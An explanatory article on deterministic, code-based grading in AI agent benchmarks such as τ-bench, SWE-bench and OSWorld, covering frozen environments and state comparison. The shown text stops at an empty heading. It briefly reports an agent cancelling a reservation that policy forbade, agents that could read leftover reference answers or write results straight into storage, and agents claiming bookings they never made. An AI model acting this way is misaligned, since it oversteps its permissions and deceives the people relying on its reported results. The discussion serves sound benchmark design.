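# Deterministic grading without model judges in benchmarks for LLM agents

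## What does it mean to grade an agent without a model judge?

A benchmark for AI agents is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. People, a second AI model or ordinary code can do the scoring. In deterministic grading, a program inspects what the agent did and returns a score, and it returns the same score whenever it inspects the same thing. Several well-known benchmarks work this way, including SWE-bench for software repair, WebArena for tasks in a web browser and τ-bench for customer service.

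A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act. The model writes a request, or tool call, such as "search flights to Oslo". The scaffold runs the search and returns the result, and the model decides what to request next, perhaps for dozens of rounds. The scaffold also supplies the model's prompts and memory. A benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together, which is why Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, count three models under two scaffolds as six agents.

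### A booking and a database

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The customer cares about whether a reservation exists in the database, which the agent's message doesn't establish.

The test case, called a task, consists of a starting state (here, a database with flights and a customer but no reservation), an instruction and a success condition. A trial is one attempt at the task. The transcript records every message, tool call and tool result in the trial. The final state is the condition of the environment, here the database, when the trial ends. A grader turns the finished trial into a score. In this case it could query the database for the reservation. A grader that read only the agent's last message would pass an agent that claimed to have booked a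 flight but hadn't. The harness sets up the database, starts the agent, records the trial and calls the grader.

The vocabulary is not settled. Papers also use "trajectory" for transcript, "episode" or "rollout" for trial and "verifier" for grader, while Anthropic's guide calls the final state the "outcome". *Messier* (2026), a corpus for comparing agents across benchmarks, notes that benchmarks also differ in how they separate task, environment and verifier.

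*τ-bench* (2024) turns the booking case into a working benchmark for airline and retail agents. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from a hidden instruction. Neither the customer nor the agent can see the database directly, and the agent can read or change it only through tool calls. Each task comes with a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. These changes define the reference state, the final state that counts as success. Some tasks also list facts that the customer must hear. When the conversation ends, code computes

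r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Because the score is a product, an agent that books the right flight but never states the price the customer asked for gets 1 × 0 = 0. Courtesy and clarity do not enter into it.

### Code, models and people

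Besides checking databases, code can compare a written answer with a stored reference answer, search a message for a required phrase, or confirm that the agent called a certain tool with certain arguments. Each such condition is called an assertion. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software projects, the grader runs the project's tests, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

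A model judge is a language model used as a grader. It usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, but judges differ in what they can read. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. One judge reads the transcript, including tool results, but doesn't open the files the agent produced. Another reads the text of the changed files after a separate service has extracted it. The paper's own judge, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the files in their original formats and runs code on them, but cannot alter the work it is grading.

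Human graders can read any kind of output, but they are slow and expensive. Dücker and colleagues had two practising investment bankers judge 2,464 yes-or-no criteria on agents' spreadsheets, slides and documents. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. This disagreement between specialists who had the files open matters when human judgment is the standard for other graders.

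What a grader reads can decide its verdict. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a trial in which a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway. The conversation ends smoothly, and the model judge that reads it passes the trial. Code that compares the final database with the reference state fails it. (One trial says nothing about which grader errs more often.)

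Many benchmarks combine code checks with a model judge. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for finance work in the construction industry, the main check for about 90% of tasks compares database states. Code also looks for forbidden changes, so an agent cannot pass by changing everything. A model judge scores only the quality of written replies. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents that call tools, in which code checks run first and a model judge then scores qualities such as tone but cannot overturn a failed check. The description "without a model judge" is therefore often true of only part of a score.

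### The grader as a function

Write τ for the transcript of a trial, s_T for the final state and ρ for the task's stored success condition. A deterministic grader is a function

score = g(τ, s_T; ρ)

that has no other inputs. Run it on the same record a year later and the score is the same. Code alone does not guarantee this. A script that checks an agent's answer against today's weather, or against a live web page, has an input outside the brackets and can change its verdict on an old trial.

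*AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) describes the environment in the same style. It begins in a fixed state s_0, and each action a_t moves it to a new state by a rule, s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). If the rule is deterministic too, anyone can rebuild the final state from the list of actions and grade it again. The simulated businesses in *AgentMercury* also have requirements that the software deliberately doesn't enforce. For example, a sale in one system may require a matching record in another. The agent has to create that record itself, and code checks afterwards whether it did. If the software created the record automatically, the check would not test the agent.

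A task often has several assertions, so the benchmark needs a rule for combining them. If four out of five hold, the trial fails under a rule that requires all of them but passes under one that requires at least 80%. Both rules are deterministic, but choosing between them means deciding what counts as doing the task.

The smallest grader of this kind may be one that Im built as a measuring instrument. It checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred, and it passes the trial if the two match. This catches the forbidden cancellation, but it would also pass an agent that ignored the customer completely on any task where the database should stay unchanged. Im describes this gap with two terms from measurement theory. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.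 The grader is reliable because it is deterministic, but its validity depends on what the code checks.

### Four things that can vary

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, describe a trial's score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. The task is the same in every trial, though its wording may be ambiguous. The agent, the environment and the scorer can each be random or fixed, as can the simulated user in benchmarks with a conversation.

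| Component | Why it may differ between trials | What holds it still |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It picks each word partly at random | Low-randomness settings, incompletely |
| Simulated user | It is a language model as well | A fixed script, which cannot answer unexpected questions |
| Environment | Slow services, usage limits, changing pages | A saved copy, or snapshot, for every trial |
| Grader | A model judge may answer differently on a second reading | Code that reads only the record and final state |

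A language model can give different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues explain that the output still varies because the servers that run these models round numbers and group requests in ways that change from run to run. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later step of the agent builds on that word.

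The harness also adds some variation through time limits and retries after errors. This variation is convenient to count as part of the environment's.

Researchers can change one component of an evaluation and keep the others fixed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on τ-bench in which people replaced the simulated user while the agent and the scoring code stayed the same, so a change of grader could not explain any shift in the scores. Mustahsan and colleagues could not separate the grader's effect as easily. They used a language model to grade the answers in their repeated trials, so the variation they measured may include some from the grader.

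Making the grader deterministic doesn't change the other three components. If an agent books the right flight in three trials out of four, a flawless deterministic grader will give it a mix of ones and zeros, and every score will be correct. The scores vary because the agent is inconsistent, which is why some benchmarks also report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials.

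### The test oracle

Long before there were agents, software testers needed a way to decide whether a program had behaved correctly. The person or mechanism that decides is called a test oracle, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the research that followed. The oracle problem is the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Often no complete specification exists, and the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program should do.

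Formally, they define an oracle as a partial function from a test run to true or false, which means it may have no answer for some runs. Im observes that a benchmark's grader, in contrast, always returns a verdict, but that this does not make the verdict valid. The grader scores trials its designer did not foresee in the same way as those the designer did. Im also points out that companies running agents for real customers usually have no stored correct outcome to compare with. Benchmark designers have one because they pick tasks whose outcome they can write down beforehand, which limits the tasks they can set.

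Barr and colleagues then introduce an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. A grader can disagree with the ground truth in two ways. A false pass is a trial that the grader passes although the agent did not do the task, and a false fail is a trial that it fails although the agent did the task. An oracle is sound if it has no false passes and complete if it has no false fails. A grader can be sound by failing every trial or complete by passing every trial, but Barr and colleagues hold that, in general, no oracle can be both.

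The ground truth is sometimes debatable. Anthropic's guide mentions a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed". The model had found a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the expected one. This is a false fail if the task was to serve the customer, but the grader may well have been right if the task was to act as the airline intended.

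### Why designers choose code, and why some do not

Code is cheap and fast to run, and when it fails a trial, a developer can see which condition was not met. Anthropic recommends deterministic graders wherever possible. If the same code grades two agents, a difference in their scores cannot come from a judge that was more lenient on one day than another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* lists drifting standards and unsupported verdicts of success among the risks of model judges, but acknowledges that such judges handle legitimate variation better.

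Training is the other major reason to grade without a model judge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grade is the reward, so the model also learns from the grader's errors. CFAgentBench rules out using its model judge as a source of reward, and Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 simulated businesses with database checks largely to supply this kind of training.

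The objection to grading with code is that it limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Dücker and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which benchmarks give up scope, open-endedness and realism for verifiability. The investment-banking tasks they study take a banker five hours on average and produce spreadsheets, slides and documents, which are graded on a median of 104 criteria per task. About a sixth of the criteria concern visual presentation, where code is of limited use. But roughly a quarter only require that a number match its source or a label match the specification. Code could check these instantly if it were given the right cell, but each agent lays out its workbook differently.

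## How is a test environment frozen?

A deterministic grader gives two agents comparable scores only if both start from the same state and the environment responds to the same action in the same way. Live websites guarantee neither, because prices change, pages move, and an agent that books the last seat on a flight leaves none for the next trial. Many benchmark designers therefore build a small environment of their own, save it, and start every trial from the saved copy.

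### From seed data to a clean restart

In the flight-booking task, the designer starts with seed data, the flights, customers and existing reservations that are in the database before any agent uses it. The designer then pins the software, which means fixing the exact version of the operating system, the database and every library. Otherwise, an update could move a button or change how the database stores a date, and the grader's code may depend on either. The first item in the checklist for designers in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is to tell the agent which versions of its tools it has.

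The environment also has to report the same date in every trial, because otherwise the correct answer to "Book me a flight next Friday" changes every week. If the environment uses chance, for example to decide which seats are taken, the designer also fixes the random seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of seemingly random numbers. Cutting off the network prevents anything outside from affecting a trial. If the network stays on, logging every request at least lets someone work out later what came in.

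The designer saves a snapshot of the environment, and the harness restores it before every trial. Otherwise, leftover data can reveal the answers. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could find them by reading beyond its own data. Zhu and colleagues cite this case and also ask designers to keep reference answers where the agent cannot reach them.

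Running a benchmark's hundreds of tasks one at a time takes a long time, so harnesses usually run many trials at once. Each trial then needs its own copy of the environment. If two agents share an airline database, one can book the seat that the other needs, and the grader will fail the second agent because of the first agent's booking.

### Copied websites

WebArena comes with its own shop, discussion forum and other sites, which run in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, so it behaves the same on another machine. Anyone who downloads WebArena's containers gets the same products and forum posts, and can replace a used container with a fresh one.

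The download can fail, though. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface between agents and web pages on WebArena-Verified, a revised edition with 812 tasks. They could run only 789 because the other 23 need a Wikipedia corpus they could not download. Their system succeeded on 67.9% of the 789 tasks, or about 536. On the full set, its score would be between 536/812 = 66.0% and (536 + 23)/812 = 68.8%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it solved. The ranking of the systems in that comparison is still valid because they all ran the same 789 tasks, but a later team that runs all 812 will be comparing its score with one from a slightly different benchmark.

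*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) hosts its websites online, so users don't have to download them. It has 112 tasks set on replicas of 11 commercial websites, with names such as Omnizon (for Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and FlyUnified (United Airlines). Prices and availability never change on their own, and dates and time zones stay fixed. The agent starts out logged in, and the replicas have no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that real sites use to block programs.

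The replicas keep their state, including every booking or message, in local storage, a small store that the agent's browser has for each website. Trials in separate browsers therefore cannot affect one another, and visiting the site's "/clear" address returns it to its starting state. For tasks that require an action, the grader compares the storage before and after the trial. A model judge grades the answers to questions that only ask for information. The agent's access to the same browser is a weakness of this design. Garg and colleagues allow some agents to run their own code inside the page, and such an agent could in principle write a booking into storage without using the site.

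### Mock services and fixed documents

An agent that works only through tool calls doesn't need web pages. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) runs an imitation mail and calendar service in memory. It holds 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items, all written around a fixed reference time. The content is synthetic, with themes from the public email archive of the energy company Enron. Besides the functions for sending and searching mail, the service has reset() and snapshot() for the harness. The snapshot() function gives the grader the records and a log of changes.

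The version used in the experiments froze too much, because it never alters its seed data. It writes the agent's changes to a separate log, but the functions that list messages still read the original mailbox. An agent that moves messages and then lists them to check its work therefore sees the old mailbox. In one inbox-sorting task, an agent moved some messages, listed messages again, created a duplicate set of folders and continued until it had used all 15 rounds. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate poor planning from the effect of the unchanged mailbox. They also ran every task on the same person's mailbox, although 30 of the 206 tasks name a different user. Mistakes like these recur in every trial because the snapshot preserves them.

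A search engine may rank pages differently from one week to the next, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with a fixed collection of documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions for agents that browse the web. The collection includes documents that people verified as supporting the answer to each question, along with hard negatives, which look relevant but do not help.

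With the documents fixed, researchers can vary how agents search them. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that query an offline search engine over the BrowseComp-Plus collection and others that search the same files with terminal commands. Changes in the web cannot explain a difference in their results. The search engine must also be fixed for two teams to run the same test. In the *BrowseComp-Plus* experiments, stronger search engines raised the agents' accuracy and reduced the number of searches they made.

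### Virtual machines

Some tasks need a whole computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets agents 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, including a spreadsheet, an image editor and a web browser, all inside a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Its disk, memory and open windows are data that the real computer can save and restore. An agent that deletes the wrong files damages only the virtual machine, and one real computer can run several at once.

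OSWorld combines a shared snapshot with a short list of setup steps for each task, because a separate snapshot for every task would have taken gigabytes each. The harness starts the virtual machine, downloads the files the task needs, and runs commands that open programs and arrange windows. Xie and colleagues wanted agents to begin in the middle of someone's work, with a document already open, because that is when people often ask for help.

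A setup recipe saves space but has to run correctly every time. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab's account of repairs to the OSWorld benchmark it maintains, describes a task that asks the agent to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The setup script places the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor hasn't finished loading, the keystrokes are lost and the agent starts from the wrong state. On newly started cloud machines, the office software sometimes took a minute to open. The lab changed the setup to wait for a file to open before continuing, and tuned the delays for different types of machine. The lab can now run up to 50 virtual machines at once, which has cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes.

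### How OSWorld went out of date

OSWorld, by Xie and colleagues, freezes the computer but leaves it connected to the live web. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld task by task, estimates that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the internet. In some of these, the correct answer changes over time, such as a researcher's citation count. For such tasks, OSWorld's grader runs a script that fetches the current value when grading. This keeps the reference answer current, but the grader is no longer strictly deterministic, and the script works only as long as the website keeps its layout.

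Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Many checks looked for particular elements in a page's HTML, the code that describes its structure, and the redesigned pages no longer had them. They estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best openly available agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section. This is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause (13/46 = 28.3%).

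These checks can be fragile. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for the coming weekend, and the grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page. Epoch AI points out that a change in the site's structure would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG Lab reports that Speedtest.net removed an export function that one task required, the car-rental site Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs, and other sites refused connections from the test machines. It also found that tasks about future bookings became invalid once their dates had passed.

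XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Fifteen months later, it had collected about 300 reported problems, and about ten people spent two months on repairs. Some of the problems came from the web, but many were ambiguous instructions or checks that rejected valid solutions. The group changed some checks to read a page's address instead of its HTML, replaced a heavily protected ticket site with a similar one, and marked tasks that were likely to change again.

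Repairs make scores harder to compare over time. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 overhaul of OSWorld changed most of the task instructions, and about another 10% have changed since. Some of an agent's gain on the newer version may come from tasks that used to be impossible. Leaving the faults in place would also have made scores hard to compare. XLANG Lab noticed that teams were making private fixes, and sometimes altering tasks to get higher scores, until each had its own version of the benchmark.

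The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), also uses copies of websites. It has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it hosts 31 websites itself, including email, banking and team chat. According to the paper, the benchmark avoids live sites because their layouts change, they block automated visitors, and nobody can reproduce their histories. Agents can still open the public web in the browser, but the services that matter to a task are copies.

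### What a snapshot leaves out

An agent with internet access can change its own environment during a trial. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages for handling tables during an OSWorld task that involved collecting contact details. The result of such a trial may depend on packages the designer never pinned, and the public registry that hosts them may offer a newer version next month or be unreachable for an hour.

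Rate limits, which cap the number of requests a program may send in a given time, can also affect results in a frozen environment. A copy of a site can include the site's limits. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the limits of WebArena's own sites prevented agents from completing tasks. An outside service's limits may also depend on how much other people are using it. XLANG Lab used to keep OSWorld's setup and reference files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked downloads for everyone when demand grew too high, so the group moved them to another host. Eight OSWorld tasks involve Google Drive itself, and most evaluations omit them because of difficulties with Google accounts, so published results often cover 361 tasks rather than 369. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness detect any service failure during an evaluation and stop the run, so that users know about the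 interruption. Otherwise the grader may count an outage as a failure by the agent.

A snapshot can also fail to freeze a simulated user, because the user's model often runs on a provider's servers. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a scaffold for long tasks, specifies almost everything else in its OSWorld 2.0 experiments, including a dated release of the benchmark with the matching machine image and mock websites, and a numbered version of the software that runs the agent's tools. But the simulated user runs on qwen3.7-plus, the same model as the agent. If another team used this setup with a different model, it would change both the user and the agent, and could not tell from the score which change had made the difference.

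### Frozen or live?

The main argument for live environments is realism. Garg and colleagues, who favour replicas, accept that synthetic sites often lack the complexity of real ones, and that agents developed on them may do poorly elsewhere. Singh and colleagues say their imitation mail service omits, among other things, network failures, rate limits, logins, and the delay before a change becomes visible everywhere. Their mailbox also holds only 65 messages, which makes searching it far easier than searching a working inbox.

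Live environments also take less work to set up. OSWorld lets people write tasks for any application without first building a simulation of it, which Xie and colleagues counted as an advantage. A benchmark that depends on replicas can cover only the sites someone has copied, and 11 or even 31 sites are a small sample of the web.

Garg and colleagues point out that an agent on a live site may spend real money, and that researchers cannot ask a real shop to run out of stock for a test. Their replicas have settings for such situations. The copy of Uber, for example, can respond slowly or fail to find a driver. *OSWorld 2.0* introduces change by delivering emails and chat messages while the agent is working, and some of these messages alter the task. These conditions are less varied than those on the real web, but another team can recreate them.

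Some research needs the live web. Kim and colleagues designed their interface to work with live pages and used live search for several benchmarks. They ran the competing systems at the same time so that all of them would have access to roughly the same web, and they blocked pages that contained the benchmarks' reference answers. From WebWalkerQA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by following links on a website, they dropped every question whose source page had disappeared or no longer contained the evidence, leaving 420 questions.

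Running agents together works well for finding out which is better this month. It doesn't show whether agents have improved since last year, because nobody can run a new agent on last year's web. A frozen environment, even a simplified one, seems hard to avoid for that comparison.

### Environments written by models

Building replicas by hand takes a long time, so Jeong and Yoon had models generate the simulated businesses in *AgentMercury*. Their system starts from a short description of a business and creates a company, then the services it uses, such as customer records, email and billing, and then the database tables. It fills the tables with starting records and adds rules that should hold across services. Tasks come last, so many tasks can share one company. For training, Jeong and Yoon used 43,300 tasks set in 4,326 companies.

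The environments stay checkable because code, not a model, runs the software and tests every rule. Each assertion checks that a record exists, that a field has a certain value, or that a field does not have a certain value. Tasks have an average of 5.4 assertions.

The generated environment can be faulty, so Jeong and Yoon also run 12 automatic checks on its structure. In one experiment, they gave models 30 new business descriptions and counted an environment as a success only if it passed all 12 checks. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 83.3% of the descriptions, and GPT-5.4 on 66.7%. A common fault was a rule that should have connected two services but had its trigger and target in the same one. GPT-5.4 made this mistake on 10 of the 30 descriptions. The environments looked well formed, and the fault was found only when code tested the connection.

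Passing the checks shows that an environment runs and is consistent, but not that it resembles a real company. The tasks may also be less varied than their number implies. In the training tasks, 8.3% have a near-duplicate in wording, usually from a different company, which suggests that the generator reuses templates. The reward settings for training include a language model as a judge in addition to the database checks.

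## How does code check what an agent did?

When a trial ends, the grader has a final state and a transcript to work with. Code can compare the whole final state with the one a correct agent would have left, test a few conditions on it, or run something the agent made. A small invented example shows where these methods disagree. An airline has three bookings:

| Booking | Customer | Seat | Status | Note |
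|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Lind | 4A | confirmed | |
| 17 | Moreno | 12C | confirmed | |
| 18 | Adeyemi | 7F | confirmed | |

Moreno asks to cancel her booking, so the status of booking 17 should change to "cancelled". Suppose four agents get this request. The first calls the tool cancel_booking(17) and stops. The second does the same but also moves Adeyemi to seat 8F, which nobody asked for. The third changes the status with a general editing tool instead, which leaves the same table as the first agent's. The fourth cancels the booking and writes "Customer cancelled by chat" in the note column.

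### Comparing whole databases

τ-bench does not store a finished copy of the correct database. Each task has a list of annotated actions, the tool calls with which a correct agent would change the data. After the conversation, the grader loads a fresh copy of the starting database, runs the annotated actions on it, and compares the result with the database the agent left. It compares hashes, short strings that code computes from the entire contents. Identical databases have identical hashes, and a change to one seat gives a different hash.

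This comparison supplies the first factor in τ-bench's reward, r_action × r_output. The second comes from searching the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. Moreno asked for no information, so r_output is 1 and the score depends only on the database. The agent that only cancelled the booking and the one that used the editing tool both pass, because the comparison ignores how the database reached its final state. The agent that moved Adeyemi fails, and so does the one that wrote the note, although the airline would probably not mind the note.

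Looking things up doesn't change the result either. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) takes eighteen tasks with reference actions from an existing benchmark and adds the lookups an agent would need to find each argument. Replaying these longer sequences on a clean database gave the benchmark's expected hash for all eighteen.

A grader can rebuild the agent's database in the same way. MASEval's *Tau2*, a third-party version of τ²-bench, has a function that replays the tool calls in a transcript, so its evaluator can reconstruct both the agent's final state and the reference state. (Its developers have not yet validated its results against the original.)

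Comparing hashes shows whether two databases differ but not where. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records with a reference state in each of its 507 cases, which include product returns and insurance claims. When the records don't match the reference, the test runner lists the fields that differ. A developer can then see whether the agent refunded the wrong item, left a support ticket open or created the ticket twice.

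Comparing whole databases works only when a task has one correct final state. If Moreno had asked to move to any flight tomorrow, several final states would be correct, and a grader with one reference state would reject most of them. τ-bench therefore writes the simulated customer's instructions so that the customer's preferences and the airline's policy together leave only one solution.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies the same rule to deliberately vague requests. Its benchmark, UI-TAU Bench, removes two to five details from each request, and the agent has to recover them from the database or by showing the simulated user a form it generates. Each request still has a single correct answer because a hidden reference action contains the complete version. A session succeeds only if its final database exactly matches the one that action produces.

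### What τ²-bench added

In τ-bench, only the agent can act on the database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer must act too. For example, a customer's phone may have no data connection. The agent has no access to the phone, so it must tell the simulated user what to do, such as turn off airplane mode, and the user has tools for doing it. The final state therefore consists of two databases, the company's records and the settings of a simulated phone.

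A τ²-bench task can combine up to five kinds of check. The database comparison and the search for required information come from τ-bench. Status assertions each test one condition in the final state, such as assert_service_status("connected"). Action matching checks that the transcript contains every tool call in the annotated solution. Natural-language assertions describe something that should have happened in the conversation, such as the agent diagnosing the cause of the problem, and a model judges whether it did.

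Telecom tasks use status assertions. These probably suit troubleshooting better than comparing the whole state, since a customer may change several harmless settings while looking for the fault.

Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks from small faults, each defined by three functions. An initialization function creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode. A solution function repairs it using a tool available to the agent or the customer. An assertion function tests whether the repair worked. A program combined faults from 15 groups to generate 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The program also tests every task without an agent by creating the faults, applying the solutions and confirming that all the assertions hold. It also confirms that the task does not count as solved until the last solution function has run, so an agent that repairs only two of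 three faults cannot pass.

The grading rules of τ²-bench have changed since Barres and colleagues described them. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which reports results on the benchmark, documents the differences between two releases. Barres and colleagues describe telecom as using only assertion functions, but in release 0.2.0, from October 2025, 20 of the 114 telecom tasks also require particular actions. Release 1.0.0, from March 2026, added a model judge to the retail domain. The rules for 112 of the 114 retail tasks now list natural-language assertions as a grading criterion, although only 40 of those tasks contain any. The same release changed the annotated actions or the customer's instructions in some retail and airline tasks without changing the task identifiers. A retail score without a release number is therefore hard to interpret, and since March 2026 it may depend partly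 on a model judge.

### Testing conditions on the final state

Checking Moreno's request takes only one assertion, that booking 17 has the status "cancelled". All four agents pass it, including the one that moved Adeyemi, because the code never checks booking 18.

AppWorld uses assertions on a larger scale. It contains simplified versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, which agents operate by writing code. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains small models on AppWorld, people wrote several assertions for each of AppWorld's 750 tasks, and all of them must hold in the final database. The tests also check for unintended changes, so an agent that sends the right payment to the right friend can still fail if it also deletes a message.

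In *AgentMercury*, Jeong and Yoon keep company-wide rules separate from the task's own assertions. Suppose the airline requires a refund record for every cancelled booking. The agent might find this rule in a policy document, while the grader checks it with a database query. An agent that changed only the status of booking 17 would pass the task's assertion about that booking but break the company's rule. Because the rule is written once for the whole company, nobody has to remember to add it to every cancellation task.

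OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, checks only the files or settings relevant to each task. Comparing the whole final state would not work, because the operating system keeps writing logs and temporary files, so even two identical trials would leave different disks. When the agent stops, the harness can bring a window to the front, save an open document or restart an application so that code can read the result. The harness then copies the relevant files or settings out of the virtual machine, and an evaluation function computes the score. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the function checks whether the browser still stores any of them.

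Getting the information needed to check a task can take a lot of work. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues opened debugging connections to the Chrome browser and the VLC media player, wrote extensions for a code editor, and used reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account details in the Thunderbird mail program. OSWorld's tasks use 134 different evaluation functions, some of which can give partial credit. Some tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by declaring that it cannot do them.

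What the harness does before the check also affects the verdict. An agent that typed the right figure into a spreadsheet but never saved the file can pass if the harness saves the file before reading it, but fails if the harness doesn't. The designer has to decide whether saving was part of the job.

### Running what the agent made

When an agent writes software, a grader can learn more from running the code than from inspecting the files. Suppose the airline's cancellation function is broken and does nothing, and four agents try to repair it. The grader runs each agent's version on booking 17 in a fresh table. One test checks that booking 17 is now cancelled. It fails with the broken function and should pass after the repair. Two other tests check that bookings 16 and 18 have kept their seats and status. These already pass with the broken function and must still pass after the repair.

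A repaired function fails the test for booking 18 if it also moves Adeyemi. A function can be very different from the airline's own solution and still pass, as long as it has the right effect. A function that adds a note also passes, because no test checks the note column.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tests for *SWE-bench* from real software projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after the developer's fix and kept only cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

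The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the repair, and it submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's repair and check whether the reported problem is gone. The other tests, a median of 51 per task, passed before the repair and check that the rest of the software still works. The patch has to pass every test in both groups.

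The developer's patch changes 33 lines on average, but the agent's patch does not have to resemble it. The method is easy to extend because popular projects already have tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java and other languages, versions for problems that involve images, and harder successors such as SWE-bench Pro.

A benchmark can also supply its own tests instead of using the project's. *Executable Ground Truth*, by C and Yashwanth, gives an agent the logs of a failing online service and asks it to edit the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the original incident from end to end to see whether it still happens. Three models fixed all five incidents, while three others fixed only one each, mainly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few to rank models, but it would be hard to pass the check with a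 convincing written diagnosis and no repair.

### Side effects and harmless differences

The three methods give these verdicts on the four agents:

| What the agent did | Whole database | One assertion | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled booking 17 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also moved booking 18 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Got the same result by another route | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also wrote a note | Fail | Pass | Pass |

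The single assertion falsely passes the agent that moved Adeyemi. The whole-database comparison falsely fails the agent that wrote a note, if the airline allows notes. The software tests get all four right, but only because someone thought to test booking 18 and left the note column untested. A test for booking 16 alone would have missed the moved seat.

A designer cannot list every change an agent might make, so the grader needs a default for unforeseen changes. Comparing the whole database counts them as errors, while an assertion that checks only part of it allows them.

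For benchmarks that compare states, Zhu and colleagues recommend including every state a successful agent could reach in the reference, and checking irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones. Listing every successful state is feasible when there are few correct outcomes. For example, if an airline accepts either marking a booking as cancelled or deleting it, the grader can store two reference states. Listing them all isn't feasible when the agent has to write a note, because too many wordings would be acceptable.

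Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, found a way to reject unexpected changes without requiring an identical database. Their benchmark has 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The grader saves the tables before and after a trial and computes the difference as three sets: added rows, deleted rows, and rows with the same identifier but different contents. For the agent that moved Adeyemi, the first two sets are empty and the third is

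{booking 17: confirmed → cancelled; booking 18: seat 7F → 8F}.

An assertion in this system names the type of change, the table, the required values and the number of rows that should match. Here it would require one updated booking with number 17 and status "cancelled". The designer can also list fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. An agent fails the task unless every change matches an assertion or affects only ignored fields. No assertion or ignored field covers Adeyemi's new seat, so the agent that changed it fails. The agent that wrote a note passes if the note column is an ignored field.

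This is stricter than AppWorld-style assertions would be without their checks for unintended changes, and more forgiving than τ-bench. It still depends on the designer's foresight. Ignoring the note column means ignoring everything in it, including an insult to the customer. (Pysklo and colleagues also write that τ-bench does not check whether an agent changed unrelated data, but this is wrong, since τ-bench compares the entire database.)

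### Checking the transcript

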